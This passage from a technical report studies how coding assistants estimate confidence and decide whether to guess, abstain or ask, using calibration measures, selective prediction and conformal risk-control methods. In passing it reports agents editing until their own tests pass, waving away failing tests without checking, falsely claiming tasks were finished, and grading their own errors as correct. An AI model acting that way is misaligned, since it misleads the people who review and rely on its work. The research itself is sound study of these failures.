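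Fixing code quickly doesn't undo the damage it has already caused. Agents can correct the payout program in two minutes, but the shop still has to recover $2,475 from each customer it overpaid. Stored data can also be hard to repair. If some entries are in cents and others in dollars, 2500 may mean either $25 or $2,500, and agents can't tell which unless another record shows it. If each production failure causes 2,000 minutes of damage, the threshold in the refund example is at least 0.95 even when correcting the dependents takes no time.

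People's time is also still part of w. After Bun's merge, its team dealt with the findings from 11 rounds of AI security review. Microsoft's .NET team used GitHub's coding agent for ten months on the code that runs .NET programs. After 878 pull requests, according to daily.dev, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. If an agent corrects a program in two minutes and a developer takes 13 minutes to review the change, the middle row of the table applies.

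Teams can also find bugs faster than they can fix them. Bun's team runs an automatic tester around the clock that sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which submits fixes, but people still review each one. Sumner reports only around 15 of these fixes so far. With hundreds, a backlog could build up even if the code took little effort to write, because someone would still have to check and release each fix.

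### The missing measurement

To calculate L properly, a team would need to know how much work it takes to fix one wrong guess, depending on when someone finds it. Neither benchmark measures this, since both count failed tests and neither includes a task of undoing a particular mistake. The survival study records whether an issue is still there, but not the work of removing it. Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of requests on clean and broken code comes closest, but it also counts failures rather than effort.

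Agents make it much easier to plant identical defects and vary when people learn about them, which the studies of human repairs did not do. A researcher could copy a project, put a wrong unit in one copy and the right one in the other, and have the same agent make 5, 20 or 80 further changes to each before revealing the mistake. The researcher would then record the agent's costs, the reviewers' minutes and the number of dependents that everyone missed.

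In the meantime, a team can make a rough estimate from its own code. It can count the places that read the value in question, add those the agent is about to build on it, and multiply the total by the time similar corrections have recently taken, including review.

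## Whether an assistant can tell when its code is likely to be wrong

Besides the estimated costs, the formula uses p, the assistant's confidence. If using the wrong unit for a refund costs 20 times as much as asking a question, the threshold is 0.95, so an assistant that reports 97% confidence will guess. This is a good decision only if the assistant is usually right when it reports 97% and tends to report lower confidence when it is about to be wrong.

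### Calibration and ranking

Imagine three assistants that each attempt ten tasks and get seven right. They differ only in the confidence they report.

| Assistant | Reported confidence | Result with a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 on every task | Abstains on all ten |
| Y | 0.99 on the seven it gets right, 0.95 on the three it gets wrong | Guesses on all ten, three wrong |
| Z | 1.0 on five tasks, all right; 0.4 on the other five, two right | Guesses on five, none wrong |

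Assistant X reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Assistant Y ranks its answers perfectly, scoring every right one above every wrong one, but its reported confidence is too high. Assistant Z is calibrated and ranks its answers fairly well, so the threshold works.

Three common measures capture these differences.

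| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by reported confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size. Y's answers all fall in the group above 0.9, where the average confidence is 0.978 and 70% are right, so the error is 0.278. With separate groups for 0.95 and 0.99, it would be 0.292. In their survey of the field, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of groups can change which method looks best.

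The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. X always reports the average success rate and scores 0.21. Z does better because it separates easy tasks from hard ones, and Y does worse because it is so overconfident.

The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence values assigned at random would score 0.5.

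A team can also plot the error rate against coverage, the share of tasks on which the assistant does not abstain, adding answers from most to least confident. Y makes no errors up to 70% coverage, then its error rate climbs to 30% at full coverage. X's error rate is about 30% at any coverage.

Y's problem is easy to fix with a record of past results. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts reported confidence into how often answers given with that confidence are actually right. This kind of conversion doesn't help X, because recalibration that keeps answers in the same order leaves the ranking score unchanged (*Last Step Matters*, 2026).

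*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated the probability that its own finished patches were correct on 100 difficult programming tasks. Its estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches were correct. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the ranking score was only 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates were therefore probably close to 35%, and an assistant using them with a threshold of 0.95 would almost never guess.

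### Token probabilities

A language model writes code one token, or short fragment of text, at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The entropy at each step, −Σ p log p, is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Averaging this entropy over the whole program gives a simple measure of the model's uncertainty.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that this average hides the few tokens that matter, since one wrong operator can break a program. Its method averages only the five highest entropies. With the model Qwen3-14B, this gave a ranking score of 0.73 on short programming problems, matching the best existing method that compares several samples, with less than a third of the computation. Entropy in code comments did worse than chance, with a score of 0.375.

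*Code-MUE* (2026) explains that token probabilities mostly reflect local choices of wording. A program can be wrong even if every one of those choices was easy. Once an assistant has named a variable "refund_cents", it will be nearly certain that it should multiply by 100, whether the column holds dollars or cents. It may also hesitate between two equally good variable names, which raises the entropy without making an error more likely. Many teams can't use token probabilities anyway, because most leading models' interfaces don't provide them.

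### Stated confidence

Asking for a numerical confidence estimate works with any model and takes little extra computation. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The ranking scores were 0.59 to 0.79 on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench and 0.70 to 0.83 on the real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Calibration error ranged from 0.055 to 0.50, so the same reported confidence can correspond to very different chances of being correct, depending on the model.

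Kaddour and colleagues got worse results on longer tasks. When three leading models from late 2025 judged finished patches, their ranking scores were between 0.51 and 0.58. Their estimates before starting work scored slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. A plausible patch may be falsely reassuring. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the patch failed.

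Asking the model to look for bugs before stating its confidence reduced overconfidence. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence in good and bad patches about equally, so it got no better at ranking good patches above bad ones. Claude Opus 4.5's ranking score rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but that could be chance.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' reported confidence exceeded their success rate. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action is more likely to justify that action than criticize it, and recommends using confidence scores only for ranking until they are recalibrated.

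### Agreement between programs

An assistant can also write several programs for the same request and compare what they do. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) run the programs on the same inputs and group those with identical outputs. They then measure either the largest group's share or the entropy of the group sizes, and use the result in an abstention rule with a formal guarantee. If eight of ten refund programs turn $25 into 2500 and two turn it into 25, the largest share is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.50. If all ten agree, the share is 1 and the entropy is 0.

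Two correct programs can look quite different, which is a problem when comparing their text but not when running them. Zhang and colleagues measured the textual similarity of ten programs per LiveCodeBench problem. The ranking scores were decent, at 0.74 to 0.80, but the calibration error was 0.26 to 0.39. The error arose because a similarity of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of being right.

The model usually has to invent the inputs too, and some may be invalid. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the nth Fibonacci number. If n is negative, one correct program may report an error, another may return 0 and a third may call itself until it crashes. The three end up in different groups even though they agree on every valid input. The researchers therefore discard inputs that make many programs crash or produce widely varying outputs, but this could also remove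 an input whose outputs differ because the programs implement different interpretations of the user's request.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) measures how far the programs' outputs differ as well as whether they differ. The size matters because, for a shop, a hundredfold difference between the refunds two programs calculate is much more worrying than a one-cent difference in rounding.

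The main weakness of agreement is that all the programs may share one misreading, as GPT-5's repeated wrong patches did in Mehta's study. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a model can also describe the same incorrect patch with stable confidence, so asking it to rate its confidence may not expose the mistake either. Disagreement on a valid input is still a useful warning, because it usually means at least one program is wrong or the request is ambiguous.

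*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which uncertainty was only weakly related to correctness, yet abstaining reduced wrong outputs to nearly zero. Both findings can hold because an assistant can make very few errors by answering only a few easy requests, so its error rate means little without its coverage, the share of requests it answers.

### Results of the assistant's own tests

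*Code Is More Than Text* also has the model write ten tests for each problem and measures confidence by the share that its program passes. The ranking score was 0.82 on HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

*FeatureArc* showed, using features built in stages, that this signal nearly disappears in longer agent tasks. One likely reason is that agents keep editing until their tests pass, so good and bad code both end with a pass. After a stage had gone wrong, only 24.5% of passing results were correct.

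Agents also ignored many of the warnings they did get. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, they dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. They had checked this in only 23 of those cases, by running the same test on the code they started from.

More thorough tests helped only a little. When the agent's checks covered every requirement, 55% of stages were correct, compared with 42% when they covered only some. A test can cover the right behavior and still expect the wrong result, like the refund test that expects 2500 in a column of dollars.

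### Internal activations and past results

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts success from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) averaged the activations at the points where an agent had chosen an action, reduced them to 64 numbers, and fitted a probe to runs with known outcomes. The probe had ranking scores of 0.65 to 0.84 on shell, database and Python tasks, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities.

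The models were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and no run lasted more than ten turns. To use a probe, a team also needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their leading models. A probe may detect that a model tends to fail at a certain kind of task, but it can't reveal which unit is used in a database the model has never seen.

A probe that appears to predict whether a run will succeed may also be tracking only how far along the run is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that the step number and output length alone gave ranking scores of 0.79 to 0.86 on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping.

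Combining signals helps because they catch different errors. In *Code Is More Than Text*, a mix of token entropy, self-written tests and agreement between plans in plain English averaged a ranking score of 0.776 across five models, compared with 0.696 for the best existing method.

Zhang and colleagues got better results on code by adding a record of past work. Their method finds the 50 most similar earlier tasks on which the model reported similar confidence and calculates how many it got right. The model then uses this record to give a new estimate, and the method averages the two numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on LiveCodeBench, the ranking score was 0.88 and the calibration error was 0.018.

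The record needs grades from an independent source. When the model graded its own past work, the estimates were worse than with no grades, because it had marked its confident errors as correct. An AI judge that agreed with the true grades 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. A software team could use later bug reports as grades, but it would have to wait for them, and any undiscovered error would count as a success.

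### How far these signals are from a high threshold

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 16 uncertainty measures on writing code, predicting defects and detecting vulnerabilities, and found none that worked reliably across all three tasks. They also tried a version of Platt scaling that gives extra weight to wrong answers, to discourage overconfidence. On short Python problems, it reduced DeepSeek-Coder-7B's calibration error from 0.223 to 0.072. At 80% coverage, accuracy was just over 70%.

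An error rate of nearly 30% among accepted guesses is far too high for a threshold of 0.95, where an error is 20 times as bad as a question. At that rate, guessing is almost six times as bad as asking about every one of those tasks. But these models had only 7 billion parameters and are old by the standards of late 2026.

Newer models make fewer errors, which helps at any coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems, and using Zhang and colleagues' method to drop the least confident 10% raised accuracy by 5.4 points, to about 90%. That might be enough for a report heading, but it is below the 0.95 threshold for a refund column.

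Even the latest models have trouble recognizing errors in work that looks more like a programmer's job. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, that the same model had written for the same request. Seven of the reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41–58% of the right programs.

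This test is harder than a threshold requires, because both programs in a pair answer the same request. An assistant deciding whether to guess can also consider how hard the request is. Hathidara trained an agent to predict its own success and found that it could recognize tasks it would fail, but was worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. Zhang and colleagues' method did better, with a ranking score of 0.79 with difficulty held constant, but most of their tasks were exam-style questions rather than programming.

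Using an AI judge to check an agent's report may not help much. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether AI judges could spot agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. On simulated customer service tasks, no judge had a ranking score above 0.65, partly because they gave too much weight to confident closing remarks. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

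### Confidence over many steps

An agent may report its confidence at every step, but a team can't always multiply these numbers to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. If they all depend entirely on the same assumption, they are right or wrong together, and the task succeeds 95% of the time. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that even perfectly calibrated confidence at each step can give an estimate for the whole task that is too high or too low.

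Asking the agent early in a task how likely it is to succeed overall does not solve the problem. *Last Step Matters* found that confidence hardly predicted failure until near the end of long tasks, whichever of three ways the researchers asked for it. By then, the agent may have built a lot of code on its mistake. Even at the end, the calibration error was 0.34.

Information from outside the model is often more useful. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,620 agent runs in which people marked every step as right or wrong. Software agents rarely noticed their own mistakes, but they often recovered because error messages and other feedback revealed what had gone wrong. This works for code that crashes, but a refund in the wrong unit produces no error message.

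### Why high thresholds are hard to check

Suppose a team wants to show that fewer than 2% of an assistant's accepted guesses are wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of n correct guesses in a row would be 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 149. The team therefore needs 149 accepted guesses with no errors to rule out an error rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Accepted tasks needed if none is wrong | If one is wrong |
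|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Many good assistants would fail this test. One with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of getting 149 guesses right in a row.

Only tasks on which the assistant guesses count towards the total, so if it guesses on one task in five, the team needs about 745 tasks to get 149 guesses. Somebody also has to check whether each guess was right, and passing the assistant's own tests is not enough to show that. The guesses should be independent, since 149 edits that all assume amounts are in cents test only one assumption. The team has to start again if it switches to a new model.

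Published experiments are often too small to confirm that an assistant's error rate is low when it is confident. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks. Even if its confidence had ranked every task it solved above every task it failed, 35 guesses without an error would only have ruled out error rates above about 8%.

The average accuracy of all accepted guesses is also weak evidence about the borderline ones. If the threshold is 0.98 and nearly all accepted guesses have confidence above 0.995, a run without errors does not show that guesses at 0.98 are right 98% of the time. To check that, the team would need many guesses close to the threshold.

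A low calibration error can hide the same problem. Suppose an assistant reports a confidence of 0.99 on 5% of its answers but gets only 80% of those right. This adds less than 0.01 to its calibration error. But if an error is 100 times as bad as asking a question, each of those guesses is, on average, 20 times as bad as asking.

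## Choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit

The cost rule needs a value for L, and some teams can't estimate one. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify the harm of either a mistake or an unnecessary handover. A team can instead decide what share of accepted guesses may be wrong, say 5%, and look for the lowest threshold that keeps errors within that limit.

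The team finds the threshold by checking past work, so only the order of the assistant's confidence scores matters, and the scores don't have to be accurate as probabilities.

### Error rate and coverage

Selective prediction is the theory of predictors that may decline to answer. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe such a predictor by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, the selective risk is the error rate on the answered cases. An assistant that guesses on 60 tasks out of 100 and gets 3 wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%.

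A stricter threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage, so a team has to decide which one to set a limit on. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two options: cap the risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Capping risk suits a team worried about bad code, while a minimum coverage suits a developer who has little time for questions.

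A limit of zero errors is rarely practical. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a strategy that achieves it by keeping every rule that fits the data so far and answering only when all those rules agree. In the refund example, the assistant would abstain until it had seen something that ruled out either cents or dollars. The strategy works well when the list of possible rules is finite and includes the true one, and the data contain no mistakes. They proved that when there are infinitely many possible rules, guaranteeing zero errors can force a predictor to abstain on every case.

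Even a less strict limit can require a lot of abstaining. Suppose an assistant would get a share μ of all tasks wrong, and the limit is α. At best, every task it declines is one it would have got wrong. If it declines a share a, the error rate among the rest is (μ − a)/(1 − a), which is within the limit only if

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) recommends calculating this minimum before trying any method. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex got 65% of its tasks wrong, so to meet a 5% limit it would have had to decline at least 63% of them, even if it were always more confident on the tasks it got right than on those it got wrong. Its confidence ranked tasks only slightly better than chance, so it would probably have had to decline nearly all of them.

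When a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, it can meet a low error limit with far fewer abstentions. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With the error rate limited to 1%, it still answered 79% of new cases and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 2% limit, it answered 85%. The chance that the true error rate exceeded the limit was at most 1 in 1,000. The researchers used about 5,000 labeled images to choose each threshold, and most software teams have far fewer graded coding tasks.

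### Learn Then Test on a small example

The lowest threshold that kept past errors within the limit may have done so by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that accounts for this by running a statistical test on each candidate threshold.

Suppose a team wants at most 10% of accepted guesses to be wrong (α = 0.1) and will tolerate a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit (δ = 0.1). It collects a calibration set of 250 past tasks for which it knows whether the assistant's code was right. These are invented results for four thresholds:

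| Threshold | Guesses accepted | Wrong | Error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.024 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 0.060 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 0.285 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate at that threshold were exactly 10%, so a small p-value is evidence that the true rate is below 10%. The team starts with the strictest threshold and works down until a p-value exceeds δ. Thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, so the team uses 0.85, and the assistant guesses on 60% of tasks. The observed error rate at 0.80 was also below 10%, but a rate that low would occur 28% of the time if the true rate were 10%.

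If the team tested many thresholds separately, one with an error rate above the limit might pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With four candidates, each p-value would have to be at most 0.025, so the 0.85 threshold would fail and coverage would drop to 40%. Testing in a fixed order avoids this loss. A threshold that exceeds the limit can pass only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The team must choose the order before it looks at the results.

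The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, if many teams repeated the procedure with new calibration sets, no more than about one in ten would choose a threshold with a true error rate above 10%. The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, though a poor score may leave no threshold that passes.

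### CodeRefuser

Zhou and colleagues' CodeRefuser applies Learn Then Test to code. For each task, a model writes 64 programs and 64 tests. CodeRefuser discards suspect tests, but it limits how many it removes for producing varied outputs, because the variety may come from the model's uncertainty rather than from a bad test. It then groups the programs by their outputs. One version abstains if no group is large enough, and another if the groups are too varied. Learn Then Test sets the cutoffs using tasks that come with reliable tests.

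The risk is H@k, the probability that k programs chosen at random from the model's attempts are all wrong. If c of n programs are right, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k wrong programs divided by the number of ways to choose any k:

H@k = C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

The main experiments used k = 3 and a limit of 0.2. With 2 right programs out of 10, H@3 is 56/120, or 0.47, so the model should abstain. With 4 right out of 10, H@3 is 20/120, or 0.17, so it should accept the task.

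But in that accepted task, 6 of the 10 programs are wrong. H@3 makes sense if somebody can try three programs and recognize a correct one. A coding assistant normally delivers one program, and a refund program with the wrong unit may look fine to the person who receives it. Setting k to 1 would match that situation more closely.

Zhou and colleagues tested four open models on HumanEval and MBPP. They mainly report abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were justified because H@3 was above 0.2. They report an average gain of 26.5 percentage points over the best existing method, which matches the HumanEval results for the version based on group size. That version's precision averaged 75% on HumanEval, compared with 48% for the best rival method on each model. On MBPP, it averaged 66%, compared with 48%, a gain of about 18 points.

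Nearly half of the HumanEval gain came from one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and only about 66 problems were left for testing after calibration. Judging from Qwen2.5-Coder's scores, CodeRefuser declined only about 43% of the HumanEval tasks it should have, so high precision doesn't mean that the accepted tasks are safe.

On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeRefuser kept its measure of risk within the limit while abstaining on about 30% of tasks. A rule based on token probabilities had to abstain on more than 80% to stay within it.

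### What the limit allows

CodeRefuser measures risk as the average of H@k over all tasks, counting each abstention as zero, so the average can be low even when the failure rate among accepted tasks is high. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) explains that selective risk is the average accepted loss divided by the share of cases accepted. If the limit is 10% and the assistant guesses on 20% of tasks, up to 0.10/0.20, or 50%, of its guesses can be wrong. A model that abstained on 80% of tasks could fail on every task it accepted and still meet CodeRefuser's limit of 0.2.

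Counting abstentions as zero has a mathematical advantage, because the risk then never rises as the threshold rises. The error rate among accepted guesses can rise, if a stricter threshold removes right answers and leaves a confident error. Some methods require a risk that never rises, although *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends one of them to other risks. Learn Then Test doesn't require this property, so a team can use that method to limit the error rate among accepted guesses directly, as in the example with 250 tasks.

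In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) set this kind of limit for code. They ran a known correct solution on many automatically generated inputs and used its outputs as tests. They then chose a threshold on the model's token probabilities, allowing for tests that had misjudged a program. On the APPS programming problems, GPT-4o was wrong 43% of the time when it answered everything. With a 30% limit, it answered 34% of the problems, and 22% of its accepted programs were wrong. On HumanEval, its error rate fell from 21% to 5%, but it answered only 16% of the problems and the results varied widely between runs.

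These experiments counted a program as correct if it seemed to pass at least 65% of the generated tests. This is a loose standard, but on APPS the error rate was almost the same under the usual standard, which requires a program to pass every test. The paper's main comparisons used error limits between 25% and 40%, which is a larger problem for a payment system. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one could meet stricter limits simply by making fewer mistakes. The method also needs correct solutions, which a team has for finished work but not for the next feature.

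A limit on the error rate among accepted guesses is only an average over tasks. Suppose an assistant with a 5% limit makes 1,000 guesses, with 19 mistakes on 950 routine edits and 31 on 50 payment edits. The overall error rate is 5%, but 62% of the payment edits are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn about this, but Zhou and colleagues word one version of their guarantee as if it applied to each task separately, a reading that Learn Then Test does not support.

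No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves this for predictions given as a range, such as "between 10 and 20". To guarantee that the range contains the true value with the required probability in every case, a method would have to give ranges of infinite average length. A coding assistant with a similar guarantee would presumably have to abstain on almost everything.

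A team can get guarantees for broad groups of tasks by calibrating a separate threshold for each, such as one for payment code and another for report headings, but each group needs its own graded tasks. *ReCIRC* (2026) offers a compromise that estimates the risk of each case and adjusts to it. The average guarantee holds even if those estimates are poor, but protection for individual cases depends on the estimates' accuracy.

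### When tasks or models change

All these guarantees depend on future tasks resembling the calibration set. Zhou and colleagues tested this by calibrating CodeRefuser on MBPP and using it on HumanEval. They report no significant decline, which is true for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the abstention precision of the version based on group size fell from 73% to 41%. Both benchmarks also consist of short Python problems, so they are much more alike than a web page and a payout program.

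Kotte found much larger failures on tasks other than programming, such as answering questions and picking out names in text. When a threshold set on one dataset was used on another, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. These tests were harsh, since the models' overall error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. A method that kept adjusting the threshold as results came in also failed in 14 of the 16 tests.

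A third method stayed within the limit every time, because it was told whether each answer was right, including those it withheld, and it abstained whenever it lacked evidence that answering was safe. Kotte proves that if a system gets this feedback only for the answers it delivers, and conditions can change in any way, no method that ever answers can guarantee the limit. A software team could get feedback on withheld answers by sometimes having the assistant write code for tasks on which it abstained, and checking that code without merging it.

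*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a method for models that keep changing while in use. It gives each candidate threshold a running score that starts at 1, rises when a guess above the threshold is right and falls when one is wrong. With a 5% limit, a right guess might multiply the score by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. A team testing one threshold could start using it once its score reached 10. That takes 94 right guesses if there are no errors, and about 26 more for each error.

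The method then uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified. Its guarantee allows the error rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as more answers are delivered, and it assumes that conditions don't drift too far between recalibrations. The method also needs an automatic check of every output, and it limits only the errors the check can detect. For example, if the check is a test that wrongly expects a refund of 2500 in a column of dollars, wrong guesses will raise the score.

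Errors are harder to limit when an agent works in steps, because it can accept bad code at each one. *CP-Agent* (2026) addresses this in competitive programming, where an agent decides after each attempt whether to submit its program or keep improving it. The method sets one limit on the risk of accepting a bad program and divides the allowance for statistical error among all the steps and candidate thresholds, so more steps require more calibration data for the same guarantee.

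### Errors with different costs

An error rate counts every mistake equally. A wrong report heading costs 5A and a wrong refund column costs 100A, where A is the cost of asking a question. A 5% error rate over 100 guesses therefore costs 25A if all five mistakes are report headings and 500A if they are all refund columns.

Using a single threshold therefore treats all errors as equally bad. If the assistant's confidence is accurate, the threshold of 0.85 in the example with 250 tasks is right only when an error is about 6.7 times as bad as asking a question. That ratio is reasonable for an error in a report heading but far too low for one in a refund column.

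A team can fix this by limiting the average loss instead, so that a wrong guess counts as its cost L and a right one as zero. Drawing on earlier theory that includes *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Kotte notes that the best rule, when the probabilities are known, is to accept cases whose expected loss is below some cutoff. If the cutoff is c, the assistant should guess when (1 − p)L < c, which is the same as

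p > 1 − c/L.

This is Chow's rule with c in place of A. A limit on average loss therefore implies a cost of abstaining, even if nobody has stated one. If a team's limit sets the cutoff c at half the real cost of a question, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90 for report headings and from 0.99 to 0.995 for refund columns. The assistant will then ask some questions that cost more than the errors they prevent. The team may accept this, for example because it promised customers a low rate of billing errors, but it can now see how much keeping that promise adds to the total cost.

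Weighting errors is also easier than estimating their cost in dollars, because only the ratios between the weights matter. A team that doesn't know what a wrong refund costs may still be fairly sure that it is about 20 times as bad as a wrong heading. The team can then count a wrong heading as 1 and a wrong refund as 20.

A team can also use a limit and costs together. Learn Then Test lets it choose any threshold that passes, so it can pick the one with the lowest estimated cost. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives guarantees for three quantities at once: the loss among accepted cases, the share of cases accepted, and the value of the accepted work minus the cost of abstaining. This prevents a system from meeting its error limit by abstaining on almost every case.

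Very large losses are harder to handle. Learn Then Test gives exact guarantees for small samples when losses have a known maximum. When they don't, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer only an approximate guarantee. It becomes reliable as the sample grows, but the sample may need to be enormous before it contains a rare, very large loss.

Conformal risk control, a related method that limits the expected loss on the next task, shows how much data a large loss can require. As *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains, the standard version assumes that the next task could bring the worst possible loss, B. With n calibration tasks, it accepts a threshold only if

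total calibration loss + B ≤ (n + 1)α,

where α is now the limit on average loss. If the worst loss is 10,000A and the limit is A per task, the team needs at least 9,999 calibration tasks, even if none of them contains an error. The paper reduces this burden by using the fact that a cautious setting often can't produce the worst loss.

Smaller samples provide little information about rare losses. By the rule of thumb in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), after 300 independent tasks without a disaster, the risk could still be about 1% per task. If a disaster causes a loss of 10,000A, that risk alone would add 100A to the average loss.

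*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control from the average of all outcomes to the average of the worst ones, such as the worst 5%. This suits a team that cares more about disasters than about typical errors, but the method can't make up for a calibration set that lacks examples of disasters. Limiting the possible damage helps more. If a person has to approve large refunds and this limits the worst loss to 200A, the standard method needs at least 199 calibration tasks instead of 9,999.

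## What it costs to ask, check or flag instead of guessing

The cost of abstaining, A, differs between searching the database, writing a test, asking, stating an assumption and declining. Some of these also remove much more of the expected loss than others. The report has so far treated A as a single number, usually the few minutes a developer needs to answer a question.

### The price of each option

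In this invented example, the assistant is 90% sure that the column holds cents, and a wrong guess would waste 500 minutes of work. Guessing silently therefore wastes 50 minutes on average. Searching the database takes the equivalent of half a minute and settles the matter 80% of the time. Asking takes five minutes and always gets the right answer. A note in the assistant's report takes half a minute to read and prevents 60% of the loss from a wrong guess. If the assistant declines, the shop loses an hour because refund records are missing.

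| Option | Price (minutes) | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Write a test based on the same assumption | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| State the assumption and carry on | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |
| Search, and guess if that fails | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Ask | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Search, and ask if that fails | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Decline | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Searching first is best because it usually makes the question unnecessary. The test would help only if its expected result came from an independent source, such as a bank statement showing what a customer received.

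Checking is cheap because the agent does the work. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) reports what agents spent on each programming task. With GPT-5, a step such as reading a file or running a command cost a little over two cents on average. Ten more steps would cost about 20 cents, the same as 12 seconds of a developer's time at a dollar a minute.

### When a question is worth asking

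Let p′ be the chance that the code will be right if the assistant asks first. Asking reduces the expected loss from (1 − p)L to (1 − p′)L, so it is worthwhile when

(p′ − p)L > A.

This is the threshold formula with the earlier allowance for answers that don't lead to correct code. If the developer knows the unit only half the time and says so when they don't, p′ is 0.95 and asking saves 25 minutes instead of 50, which is still worth a five-minute interruption.

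If no possible answer would change the code, p′ equals p and asking the question wastes time. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that looks for many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answers.

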